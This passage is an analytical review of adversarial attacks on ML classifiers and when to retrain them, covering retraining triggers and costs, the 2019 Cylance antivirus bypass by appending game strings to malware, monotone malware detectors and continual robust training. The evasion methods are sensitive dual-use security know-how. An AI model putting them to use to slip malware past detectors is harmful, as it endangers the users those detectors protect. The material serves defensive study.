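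Bouras and colleagues conclude that the defence works best when the training budget equals or slightly exceeds the attack strength. The results support this at strength 0.15, where the smallest budget did worst. But at strength 0.25, with images built against the hardened model, the three budgets performed within about a point of each other, and the smallest did better than the largest. The training settings may partly explain this, because twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.20. PGD could therefore reach the larger budgets only if it started from an already altered image, as some versions do.

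Clean accuracy fell from 99.37% to 98.55% as the budget grew. The table doesn't give the original model's clean accuracy, so it doesn't show how much hardening lowered that accuracy.

The larger gap is in the choice of attacks. Bouras and colleagues tested the hardened model only against FGSM, at three strengths, and not against PGD, the attack they had used to train it. In the digit experiment described earlier, repeating the FGSM step raised the attack's success from 46 images in 100 to 91. A model trained on PGD images should resist repeated steps better than the digit model did, but Bouras and colleagues did not measure this. They also did not test query-only attacks or attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, and they set no standard that the hardened model must meet before it goes into service.

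### Why overall accuracy is a poor trigger

The monitor needs the correct label for each input to measure accuracy, but a production system seldom has it when the input arrives. The experiment had labels because the attacker altered images from a labelled set, whereas a malware team may wait days for an analyst's judgement. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) builds this delay into its model. If labels arrive $\tau$ steps late, any accuracy figure at time $t$ describes the system no later than $t - \tau$. With a three-day delay and 48 wrong outputs a day, the attackers in the running example would obtain 144 wrong outputs before the first could affect the monitor.

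A fall in accuracy also doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose an office replaces its scanners and the new ones produce paler digits. Accuracy drops, and the Kubeflow pipeline responds with adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist small pixel changes, but the model needs examples of pale digits instead. Sadeghian and colleagues describe a related confusion between drift, which is real change in the data, and faulty data from a broken component. A monitor that tracks only errors can't distinguish the two, and a model retrained on faulty data learns the fault.

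Their design allows retraining only when a detector has signalled a change, enough labels have arrived, and measured performance has fallen. If there is evidence of change but the other conditions are not met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model must first pass a two-stage trial, and the system restores the old version if the trial goes badly.

This design is sensible, but its results were mixed. Sadeghian and colleagues compared it with six other policies on 13 streams of data. When the penalty for retraining was low, policies that retrained often did best. When it was no greater than the penalty for a single error, removing the trial stage improved the outcome on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher retraining penalties, the design beat periodic retraining, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties.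 The streams contained drift and faulty data but no adaptive attacker, so the results are weak evidence of how much the safeguards would help against one.

Even with instant labels and no drift, a rare attack barely changes overall accuracy. The attacked figures in the Kubeflow table come from sets in which every image is attacked. If the original model scores about 99% on clean digits, attacked images would have to make up about 8% of traffic at strength 0.25, or 14% at strength 0.15, before overall accuracy fell by five points. In the running example, 100 successful attacks lower accuracy by only 0.1 points, so attackers with a 48% success rate would need to send more than 10,000 files a day to trigger retraining.

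A lower threshold wouldn't solve this. If analysts label 1,000 random uploads a day and the model errs on 1% of ordinary files, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points from one day to the next, roughly six times the effect of 48 wrong outputs among 100,000. The sample would also contain, on average, only one attack upload a day.

Labeling the uploads that the detector flags makes more sense. If the detector still catches 90 of the 100 attack uploads, reviewers will find about 43 model errors among those 90. That is 4% of the 1,089 flagged uploads but 48% of the confirmed attacks. The team can compare the 48% with its acceptance bar, but the 4% depends mostly on how many false alarms the detector raises.

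### Retraining on a detector's flag or a falling F1 score

In an older system, *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023), the detector's flag itself triggered adversarial retraining. The system predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines from sensor data, and it used standard training when the detector found no attack. Adversarial retraining reduced prediction error under attack by 40% on average, but made predictions on clean data significantly worse. Across the attacks tested, switching between the two gave lower errors than using either one alone.

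But a flag doesn't show whether the existing model already handles the attack, and the detector did worse when attacks were rare. Gungor and colleagues measured its performance with the F2 score, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to missed attacks. On one of their four datasets, the score fell from 98% when attacks made up a fifth of the inputs to 78% when they made up one in a hundred. In the running example, they make up one in a thousand. A team that retrained whenever the detector flagged something would retrain every day, and most of the flags would be false.

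*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* describes a retraining rule based on measured performance. Analysts maintain a collection of labelled events, and the system tests its classifier on the whole collection each day. It retrains if accuracy averaged across categories falls below 90%. This average gives a rare attack the same weight as a common one. With one category for normal traffic and six for attacks, complete failure on one attack lowers the average by about 14 points. But analysts must first recognise a new attack and add examples of it, so the rule can't replace detection.

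The simulation described earlier tested this rule using F1 scores. The original model scored 0.905 on three familiar attack types and 0.465 on three new ones. After retraining on old and new data, it scored 0.811 on a mixture of all six. These scores can't be compared directly because they come from different traffic. On the mixture, retraining raised the score from 0.596 to 0.811, but it lowered the score on the familiar attacks from 0.905 to 0.817.

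None of the retrained model's scores reached 0.90. If the operator applied the rule to F1 every day, it would trigger another retraining the next morning, and probably the morning after. The threshold must be one that a retrained model can meet, and a value that suits one system may not suit another. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), a threshold tuned on an airline dataset did not transfer reliably to an electricity dataset.

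### What retraining costs and what it saves

None of these triggers includes the price of retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add it to the cost of the model's errors. In slightly simplified notation, the total over $T$ periods is

$$C = cR + eN\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t,$$

where $R$ is the number of retrainings, $c$ the cost of each, $N$ the number of predictions per period, $e$ the cost of an error, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ the error rate of the model in service during period $t$. Regol and colleagues found that rules triggered by a detected shift in the data work well when retraining is cheap, but retrain far too often when it is expensive. Their own method forecasts future error rates from past ones. That is reasonable for gradual drift and much less safe when an attacker can change methods overnight.

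For an attack, the team needs separate prices for the two kinds of error. Let $n_a$ be the number of attack uploads a day and $n_o$ the number of ordinary ones, with costs $c_a$ and $c_o$ per error. If retraining lowers the attack success rate by $\Delta s$ and clean accuracy by $z$, then

$$\text{net saving per day} = c_a n_a \Delta s - c_o n_o z.$$

Dividing the cost of retraining by this figure gives the number of days until it has paid for itself.

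Suppose a successful attack costs $500, an ordinary error costs $2, retraining costs $20,000, and the new model's clean accuracy is 0.1 percentage points lower. The lower accuracy causes about 100 extra errors a day, which cost $200 a day. The table compares two attack volumes. For the rows that start at 4%, we generously assume that retraining stops the attack altogether.

| Attack uploads a day | Success rate before and after | Saved on attacks per day | Net saving per day | Time to recover $20,000 |
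|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% to 0% | $200 | about $0 | never |
| 100 | 4% to 0% | $2,000 | $1,800 | 11 days |
| 10 | 48% to 4% | $2,200 | $2,000 | 10 days |
| 100 | 48% to 4% | $22,000 | $21,800 | less than a day |

At ten attack uploads a day and a 4% success rate, the attack costs as much as the accuracy lost by retraining, so retraining never pays for itself. At the running example's volume of 100 a day, retraining pays for itself within a day if it cuts the rate from 48% to 4%. The same model produced both starting rates, 4% on replayed files and 48% under the re-optimised attack, so a team that uses only the replay result in this calculation is assuming that the attackers will never adapt.

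A working detector reduces the damage the team has to weigh when deciding whether to retrain. If the detector flags 90% of attacks and reviewers hold every flagged upload, only a tenth of the wrong outputs do damage, as if the volume had fallen from 100 to 10. The team can count on this only after testing the detector against the re-optimised attack.

The loss of clean accuracy may be larger than assumed. In the Kubeflow experiment, raising the training budget from 0.10 to 0.30 lowered clean accuracy by 0.82 points, which would cost about $1,600 a day here. Two models that Bouras and colleagues trained with the same budget of 0.25 differed by 0.09 points, so a single comparison can't reliably establish a loss of 0.1 points.

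*When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model continues to make predictions until its replacement is in service. At 100 attack uploads a day and a 48% success rate, each day of waiting costs $24,000, which is more than the cost of retraining. The operator should therefore contain the attack first, and then compare retraining with the situation after containment. If a new filter has already cut the success rate to 4%, the upper rows of the table apply.

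### Whether a robust model is worth having

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by $z$, when a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. To favour robustness, they assume that every attack succeeds against an ordinary model. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

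$$z = Ap.$$

If the deployed model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. In the running example, attacks make up 0.1% of inputs, so the robust model could lose no more than about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Adversarial training can also need from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as standard training, which counts further against the robust model.

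Raff and colleagues also expect few such attacks, because attackers usually have easier options. Someone able to alter a hospital scan undetected could more easily change the written diagnosis. A malware author can hide a file's contents with an ordinary packing tool instead of calculating gradients. Attackers with full knowledge of a model may succeed every time, but Raff and colleagues cite tests in which those with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time.

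The surrounding system often provides an easier defence, such as verified accounts, hand-written rules or a second check. Raff and colleagues describe a case in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. They recommend registration in person and cryptographic keys, which would have protected the office without a better face classifier. The Kubeflow insider attack is similar because it begins with a failure of access control.

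This is a good argument against hardening every classifier in advance, but it is weaker once an operator has detected an attack. Raff and colleagues assigned the likelihood of each type of attack by judgement, and the operator can now count the attacks instead. They set the two error costs equal only for simplicity, and accept that an attack may cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary mistake. If a successful attack costs $500 and an ordinary mistake $2, and retraining cuts the success rate of 100 attack uploads a day from 48% to 4%, the operator could give up about 11 points of clean accuracy before the daily saving disappeared. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, banks and suppliers whose models run inside other companies' products.

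Attacks can also become more frequent once a method is known to work, because other people can copy it. The attack volume used in last month's calculation may then be far too low. Raff and colleagues concede part of this. They expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way in if a company improves only its other defences, and they advise including robustness in the long-term plan.

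An operator who decides against retraining should therefore work out how many attacks a day would reverse the decision. If the team would replace the model after 90 days anyway, retraining costs about $222 a day, plus $200 a day for the lost accuracy. It becomes worthwhile at about 21 attack uploads a day if it would cut the attack's success rate from 4% to zero, and at two a day if it would cut the rate from 48% to 4%.

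Raff and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of predictions, which gives an upper limit on the share of attacks in the traffic. By the rule for zero successes given earlier, analysts would have to examine more than 14,000 random uploads and find no attacks to be 95% confident that fewer than 21 arrive each day. In practice, the team will learn of a rise sooner from flagged uploads and user reports, as long as someone counts the confirmed attacks each week.

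## The 2019 bypass of Cylance's malware classifier and the vendor's fix

In July 2019, an attack on the malware classifier in CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product, became public before its vendor knew about it. The vendor, Cylance, which BlackBerry had just bought, changed the product within days. The attack, Cylance's description of its fix and an outside assessment of that fix are all public, but the test results behind the fix are not.

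### How strings from a game changed the score

Skylight Cyber took the classifier apart and described its workings in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). A parser first extracts properties from a program file, such as its timestamp, sections and every readable string of text. The engine compares these properties with values stored in the model, and each match raises or lowers some of 7,000 feature values. A neural network then reduces the 7,000 values to a single score, which the product's log shows on a scale from -1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless).

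A second mechanism could override this score. It compared each file with profiles of a few dozen program families and put close matches on a list of trusted or banned files. One trusted family was an online game. Skylight's researchers suspected that Cylance had added the list to correct false alarms and had later trained the model to favour the same families. Imitating a trusted profile closely would have meant controlling thousands of features, so the researchers instead bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings from its main program and appended them to a malicious file.

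The file was a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. Its score rose from -852 to 999. The researchers then kept only the strings that the model looked up, which cut the addition to 60 KB. The malicious code did not change. In September they identified the game as Rocket League and added that other games, including Fortnite, worked too.

Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, attack and write-up took about a week. He and his colleague did not warn the vendor before publication because they considered the method a "passive bypass" and not a software vulnerability, but they supplied the technical details afterwards.

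### The reported success rates

Skylight tested the Center for Internet Security's top ten malware programs for May 2019, then 384 malicious files from online repositories. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports the single-addition result for the larger set. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability note from the CERT Coordination Center, the US vulnerability coordination centre, gives the vendor's own figure.

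| Test | Files | Share that passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Leading malware of May 2019 | 10 | 100% |
| Repository files, strings added once | 384 | about 84% |
| Repository files, strings added several times | 384 | 88.54% |
| Vendor's internal test | not stated | 50% |

Reported bypass rates for the 384 files ranged from "over 83%" in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* to "close to 90%" in Skylight's own summary. Most of the difference comes from whether Skylight added the strings once or repeatedly.

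The ten-file test succeeded on every file, but if the trials were independent, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%. The larger test succeeded on 340 of 384 files, which gives a 95% interval of about 85% to 92% if the files were independent. Files from malware repositories often aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater.

A file that the product already rated harmless could also have counted as a success. There can't have been many of these, because the average score before the addition was -0.92 on a scale from -1 to 1. If the cutoff was near zero, at most 8% of the files were rated harmless before the addition. Excluding all of them would still leave a success rate of about 82% for a single addition.

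The vendor's 50% figure is harder to interpret because the CERT Coordination Center, which describes it as a "bypass creation success rate" from internal testing, does not describe the sample or explain how the vendor counted a success. The disagreement between the rates hardly matters for the robustness verdict. A model that fails on half of the altered files does not withstand the attack under any sensible acceptance threshold, and the CERT Coordination Center judged that an attacker would need little effort to find a working bypass at either rate.

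### Was the bypass universal?

Skylight called its method universal, meaning that a simple addition works on almost any malicious program. Earlier bypasses had needed time and skill for each program. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed a problem soon after publication, but on 21 July it denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances.

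Skylight's percentages measure how often the classifier's score changed from malicious to benign, while BlackBerry Cylance was also describing the whole product. Its longer statement cited other protections, such as memory defence and control over scripts and devices. Both accounts could be true if the same strings made the classifier miss most of the malicious files and another component then stopped many of those files from doing harm.

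To decide between Skylight's claim and the vendor's, a tester would take a fresh sample of malware that the product blocks, append the same strings to every file, and run each file on a machine with all of the product's components switched on. The tester would record the classifier's label and whether anything else stopped the file. If most of the files passed the classifier and then ran freely, Skylight would be right about the product as well as the model. If other components stopped most of them, the vendor's description would be more accurate. The "certain circumstances" claim needs a separate test, in which the vendor would say in advance which kinds of file were vulnerable and then show on new files that the others were not.

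Skylight ran altered malware on virtual machines with Cylance's product installed, and no protection stopped it. But Skylight didn't report how many files it ran or which protections were active, so the result can't be used to calculate a bypass rate. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the machine-learning verdict took precedence. This is consistent with Skylight's result, since signatures and rules can't do much if the classifier can overrule them.

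The evidence therefore supports calling the bypass "universal" only in the sense that one fixed list of strings worked on most programs. By Skylight's own count, the strings failed on 44 of the 384 files even after being added repeatedly.

### The three-part fix

The vendor described three changes. They fall on different sides of the line between retraining a model and repairing the system around it.

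The vendor first added anti-tampering controls to the parser, which detect manipulated features and keep them from influencing the score. This change to preprocessing needs no retraining, but it still creates a new production model in the sense used here, because the same file may now reach the neural network with different feature values. The vendor would have to repeat its tests on ordinary files as well as on attacks, since legitimate installers also carry large blocks of text.

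The vendor also said it had "strengthened the model itself" to detect when certain features become "proportionally overweight". This could mean either that it retrained the network to give less weight to strings, or that it added a rule on top of the old network to limit how far one group of features can move the score.

Finally, the vendor removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Removing inputs normally requires retraining, because the network learned its remaining weights with those inputs present. An engineer can instead set the removed features to a constant and keep the weights unchanged, but this shifts the scores of ordinary files, which then need checking. The vendor also did not say which of these it had done.

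The timing is only weak evidence of whether the fix involved retraining. Cylance normally retrained its models about every six months, according to Permeh, and it announced the fix three days after the disclosure. Permeh had predicted that retraining would not take long once he knew the details. Ashkenazy expected it to be slow, because without the preference for games, the product raised false alarms on them. He told SearchSecurity that the vendor could quickly block the known strings, but that attackers would easily get around this. A real fix, he said, would require choosing new features, relying much less on strings, retraining and validating carefully.

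The vendor's public statements don't give the new model's attack success rate or its false-alarm rate on games and other ordinary software. Those two measurements would have resolved most of the uncertainty. The vendor does say that such models "require periodic retraining", which is reasonable in general but doesn't explain what happened to this one.

Cylance could also have avoided false alarms on games by keeping a list of hashes of known game files, rather than treating strings from games as a sign that a file was safe. Appending even one byte to a file changes its hash, so malware with game strings attached would not match the list. However, the list would need an update whenever a game changed, and Cylance had sold its product partly on needing few updates.

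### One product with two robustness verdicts

On 21 July the vendor said it had fixed the issue in its cloud scoring and would release a new version of the software on customers' machines in the next few days. Until then, the same altered file could get the correct label from the cloud service and the wrong one from a laptop, so any claim that CylancePROTECT withstood the attack had to specify the version. The operator also needs to know how many machines still run the old version.

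An average success rate over both versions is a poor substitute for separate rates. Suppose the attack succeeds on 5% of files against updated machines and on 85% against the rest. If 90% of machines are updated, the average is 13%, which matches neither group. An attacker who can find out which machines are out of date can target them and succeed on 85% of files.

The copies of the model on customers' machines were also more exposed than the cloud service, but the vendor repaired the cloud service first. Skylight had found the model inside the installed product and written a small program that called the scoring function directly, so it could test as many files as it liked without the vendor seeing. Microsoft describes malware authors doing the same kind of testing, adjusting each new build against an offline copy of an antivirus product until it passes. Attackers can't test a cloud classifier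 unobserved, because every query reaches the defender.

It is unclear when the rollout finished. On 31 July the vendor said it had fully fixed the vulnerability and deployed the patch automatically. In a note published the next day, the CERT Coordination Center told customers that products connected to the vendor's services since 21 July should have applied the patch silently. But on 21 July the vendor was promising the endpoint update for later that week, so the installed version would have been a more reliable check than the date of the last connection. On 7 September, Skylight reported that its strings still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart AV. The vendor had told Skylight that the enterprise edition was fixed, but Skylight had not been able to verify this.

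### What the CERT Coordination Center expected of the patch

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific strings that Skylight had used, and to make similar bypasses harder to find. It therefore expected the new version to withstand a replay of the original attack, but was not as confident that it would withstand a re-optimised one. It thought the features left in the model "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and it did not expect an easy solution.

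The centre inferred this from the resemblance between Cylance's neural network and networks that researchers had already deceived in face recognition and self-driving cars. It did not test the patched product. It acknowledged that the analogy was weak in one respect, because a program file has to keep working after the attacker changes it, and this might limit attacks in a way that doesn't apply to photographs. In 2019 the centre knew of no public evidence on this point.

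Because of this doubt, the centre advised customers to install the patch and also keep a second layer of detection, for example on the mail server or the web proxy. It advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with public attack tools such as CleverHans (which has since become inactive). The centre also warned that Skylight's way of recovering features would probably work on other companies' products.

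### Models whose score cannot fall when content is added

Skylight's attack is called additive because the attacker adds harmless-looking content and removes nothing. Spammers used the same idea when they padded messages with words common in legitimate email. Additive attacks work on any classifier that treats some features as evidence that an input is harmless. Suppose a suspicious function adds 3 points to a file's malware score, each game string subtracts 0.01, and the product blocks files that score above zero. An attacker needs about 300 strings to get the file through.

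A monotone classifier prevents this kind of bypass because adding a feature can never lower its malware score. The simplest version adds up weights that are all zero or positive, so a string from the game can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the condition exactly. Let $P \preceq_M P'$ mean that an attacker can turn program $P$ into program $P'$ using a stated set of changes $M$. Let $\phi$ turn a program into features, let $f$ turn the features into a malware score, and let $\tau$ be the blocking threshold. If the attacker's changes can never lower a feature, and higher features never lower the score, then

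$$P \preceq_M P' \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(P) \le \phi(P') \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(P)) \le f(\phi(P')).$$

Any program that scored at least $\tau$ before the change therefore still does so afterwards, however much the attacker adds. Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features. The detector's own yes-or-no decision can serve as the single feature, so the converse gives little help in finding useful features.

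The guarantee depends on the features as much as on the classifier. Adding text cannot lower the count of suspicious strings, but it can lower their proportion, so a model that uses proportions loses the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the changes in $M$. If an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, the count for the original function drops. Gimenez and colleagues propose learning combined features from examples of such attacks, but say the result is robust only to what those examples cover.

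Microsoft had already added monotone models to its cloud antivirus service in late 2018. Soon after Skylight's disclosure, it cited the game-string attack as one that these models help prevent. It reported that one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught. The monotone models detected less malware overall than Microsoft's ordinary models, so the company ran both kinds and used a further model to combine their outputs. This arrangement keeps the formal guarantee only if the combining step preserves it. If a falling score from an ordinary model can outweigh a steady score from a monotone one, added content may still get a file through. Blocking every file that the monotone model blocks would avoid this problem, but it would also block every harmless file that model flags by mistake.

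The method generally lowers the detection rate. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018), which inspired Microsoft's models, calls this "the cost of security". Attackers who can delete content as well as add it pose a further problem. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared models on 3,461 malicious PDF files. Monotone models had the best guarantees against insertions, but models trained to resist both insertions and deletions held up better against unrestricted attackers.

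### MalSets and the test of each monthly model

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to reduce the cost of security. Their detector, MalSets, examines the strings that a standard tool extracts from an Android app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A text encoder turns each string into numbers, and a small network turns those into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, the model keeps only the largest value that any string produced. If $S$ is the set of strings in the app and $o$ is whatever the attacker adds, then for every position $j$

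$$r_j(S \cup o) = \max\big(r_j(S),\, r_j(o)\big) \ge r_j(S).$$

The malware score is a weighted sum of these 200 values, with no negative weights. Added strings can therefore only raise the score or leave it unchanged. An ordinary network sums contributions from all features at its first layer, where negative ones can cancel evidence that a file is malicious.

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They then attacked each monthly version from July 2022 to December 2024. An operator who retrains regularly would also have to attack each new version.

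Each of the five attacks adds at most 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious app. The weakest picks pieces at random, and another picks at random among pieces that change a feature the detector uses. Two others query the detector's score while adding pieces. The strongest, a white-box attack called APG, always picks the piece that lowers the score the most.

Success means that an attack turned a detected malicious app into an undetected one. With $D_m$ for the malicious apps that the detector caught in month $m$ before the attack, and $E_m$ for those among them that then escaped, the pooled rate is

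$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_m E_m}{\sum_m D_m}.$$

Neither count includes malware that the detector missed even without the attack. This fairly measures what the attack adds, but it makes success rates hard to compare between detectors. In one analysis, APG defeated one detector on 109 of 109 apps and another on 549 of 549. Both rates are 100%, although the second detector had been catching five times as much malware. An attack can likewise have a success rate of zero against a detector that catches very little. Herzog and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses malware for any reason.

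The table compares MalSets with a version that lacks the restriction on its final weights, and with four other detectors. DRMD, RAMDA and DeepDrebin are neural networks from earlier research. MonoGBT is an older kind of monotone model built from decision trees. For the last two columns, APG altered every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and the monthly retraining included the altered apps. All figures are percentages.

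| Detector | F1, no attack | APG success | F1 under APG | APG success, with retraining on attacked apps | F1, with retraining on attacked apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| MalSets without monotone weights | 48.1 | 96.5 | 2.3 | 24.5 | 36.7 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 32.3 |
| RAMDA | 36.3 | 64.4 | 15.2 | 36.2 | 25.2 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 55.4 | 17.4 |
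| MonoGBT | 23.9 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 23.9 |

The zeros for the two monotone models follow from the mathematics, so they confirm little more than that the software works as designed. The F1 scores are more informative. Making MalSets robust to additions lowered its score by about ten points compared with the unrestricted version, but it still scored 14.5 points higher than MonoGBT and slightly higher than DeepDrebin, which has no protection.

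Whether giving up ten points of F1 is worthwhile depends on how much malware arrives with added content. F1 equals $2T/(T+F+P)$, where $T$ is the malware caught, $F$ the false alarms and $P$ all the malware present. These attacks change only $T$. By this formula, the unrestricted model's F1 drops from 48.1 to 38.4 when it loses a quarter of its detections. APG succeeds 96.5% of the time, so attackers would have to use it on about 26% of all malware to cause that drop. The random attack succeeds 46.9% of the time, so they would have to use it on about 53%. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages over months. An operator who knows how much harm a missed file and a false alarm each cause should weigh those harms instead.

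Retraining on the attacked apps helped several ordinary detectors a good deal. It cut APG's success rate against the unrestricted model from 96.5% to 24.5%, even though the attacker adapted to each new version, and brought that model's F1 within two points of MalSets's. This attacker stopped as soon as an app passed as benign. A second attacker kept adding code until the detector was also confident enough that analysts would not select the app for labelling. Its success rate was also 24.5%, but the model's F1 fell to 30.3. Retraining did not help an older linear detector, against which APG still succeeded every time.

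These results bear on the question the CERT Coordination Center left open in 2019. APG may only add code that leaves the malicious functions intact, yet it defeated every ordinary detector in the comparison except RAMDA at least 95.7% of the time. The need to keep a program working evidently gives little protection, at least for Android apps when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. However, the tests relied on precomputing how each piece of code affects the extracted features.

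The solution would not apply directly to a product like Cylance's. Windows detectors also use features such as byte histograms and header values, which added content can raise or lower, and malware authors routinely pack or rewrite Windows files. Herzog and colleagues' tests excluded attacks that remove or disguise malicious features, and an attacker who can do either does not need to add game strings.

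## Image classifiers that meet one new attack after another

The guarantee in MalSets covers only the addition of content. An attacker can alter a photograph in other ways, such as shifting its colours or bending it slightly, and a classifier that resists one of these may fail against another. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a benchmark on which the best image defence kept only 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack. They think a single model is unlikely to withstand every future attack, and argue that developers should also plan how to update a deployed model quickly.

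An operator in this position needs an acceptance criterion that allows time to update the classifier. The 2024 paper proposed one called continual adaptive robustness. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) define it formally and test a training method designed to meet it.

### A limit that tightens after a grace period

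Let $K(t)$ be the set of attacks that the defender knows at time $t$, and $h_t$ the model in service at that time. The standard measures the model's loss over all known attacks together:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_t,t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)} \ell\big(h_t(P(x,y,h_t)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

For each input $x$ with correct label $y$, the formula takes the largest loss $\ell$ that any known attack $P$ causes, then averages these losses over all inputs. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the result is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under at least one known attack. Each attack depends on the model $h_t$, so the tester has to re-optimise every known attack against each new version instead of only replaying old attack images.

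The defender chooses two tolerances, $\delta_{\text{known}}$ and a larger $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$, and a grace period $\Delta t$. If $T(P)$ is the time at which the defender discovered attack $P$, the model must always satisfy

$$\mathcal{L}(h_t,t)\le\begin{cases}\delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if } t-T(P)<\Delta t \text{ for some known attack } P,\\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

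Suppose the operator in the running example sets the strict limit at 5%, the looser limit at 50% and the grace period at 14 days. It has known about one attack since January, and on 2 March it discovers the attack that succeeds on 48% of files. The table gives the share of malicious files that get through under at least one known attack.

| Date | What happens | Files that get through | Limit | Met? |
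|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Only the January attack is known | 3% | 5% | Yes |
| 2 March | The operator discovers the new attack | 49% | 50% | Yes |
| 9 March | A retrained version enters service | 6% | 50% | Yes |
| 16 March | The grace period ends | 6% | 5% | No |
| 18 March | A further version enters service | 4% | 5% | Yes |

The version of 9 March lets through 3% of files under the January attack and 4% under the new one. Both rates are below 5%, but the two attacks succeed largely on different files, so 6% of files get through under at least one of them. Whether a classifier is "robust enough" under the standard therefore depends on all known attacks together and on how recently the operator found the newest one. The operator still has to choose the numbers, based on how much harm an error does and how long the operator can contain an attack by other means.

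The formal definition has two loopholes. During the grace period, the looser limit applies to old attacks as well as the new one, so a model that started letting through half the files under the January attack would still comply. If the operator discovers a new attack every ten days, a 14-day grace period never ends, so the strict limit never applies.

In the 2024 paper, Dai and colleagues define a related goal, adversarial resilience, in a way that closes the first loophole. The definition requires the model to stay within the strict limit on older attacks at all times and adds a separate limit on errors on clean inputs. An operator would do well to adopt both conditions and to cap the number of days per quarter on which the looser limit may apply.

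### Why union accuracy can be lower than every single accuracy

Union accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set. In the invented example below, the model misclassifies one of five images under each of three attacks.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Correct under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | No |
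| 2 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | No |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | No |
| 4 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| 5 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** | **40%** |

An attacker who can choose the attack for each image defeats the model on three images out of five, so union accuracy is 40%. If all three errors had been on the same image, it would have been 80%. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy against any single attack, and it can't be lower than 100% minus the sum of the error rates.

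One of Dai and colleagues' classifiers was correct on 57.88% of images under one attack and 54.27% under another, but on only 48.13% under both. A tester can't calculate the last figure from the other two, so they have to save the result for every input under every attack.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Dai and colleagues ran their experiments on three image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNette is a ten-category part of the larger ImageNet collection. Their main sequence consists of four attacks:

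- The $\ell_2$ attack limits the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes.
- StAdv moves pixels slightly, which bends the image.
- The $\ell_\infty$ attack limits the change to any one pixel, as FGSM and PGD did in the digit experiments.
- ReColor shifts the image's colours.

Continual robust training starts with adversarial training against the first attack for 100 passes through the data. When a new attack arrives, the defender fine-tunes the model by training it from its existing weights for another 10 passes.

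The simplest approach is to fine-tune on the newest attack alone. On CIFAR-10, the initial model's accuracy was 69.70% under the $\ell_2$ attack and 2.08% under StAdv. Fine-tuning on StAdv raised accuracy under StAdv to 54.50% but lowered it under the $\ell_2$ attack to 45.45%. Fine-tuning on the $\ell_\infty$ attack then cut accuracy under StAdv to 11.17%, and fine-tuning on ReColor cut it to 3.93%.

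Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. An operator could easily overlook it because the final model scored 90.41% on clean images, almost as much as the initial model, and 69.03% under ReColor. Its union accuracy over the four attacks was only 2.49%.

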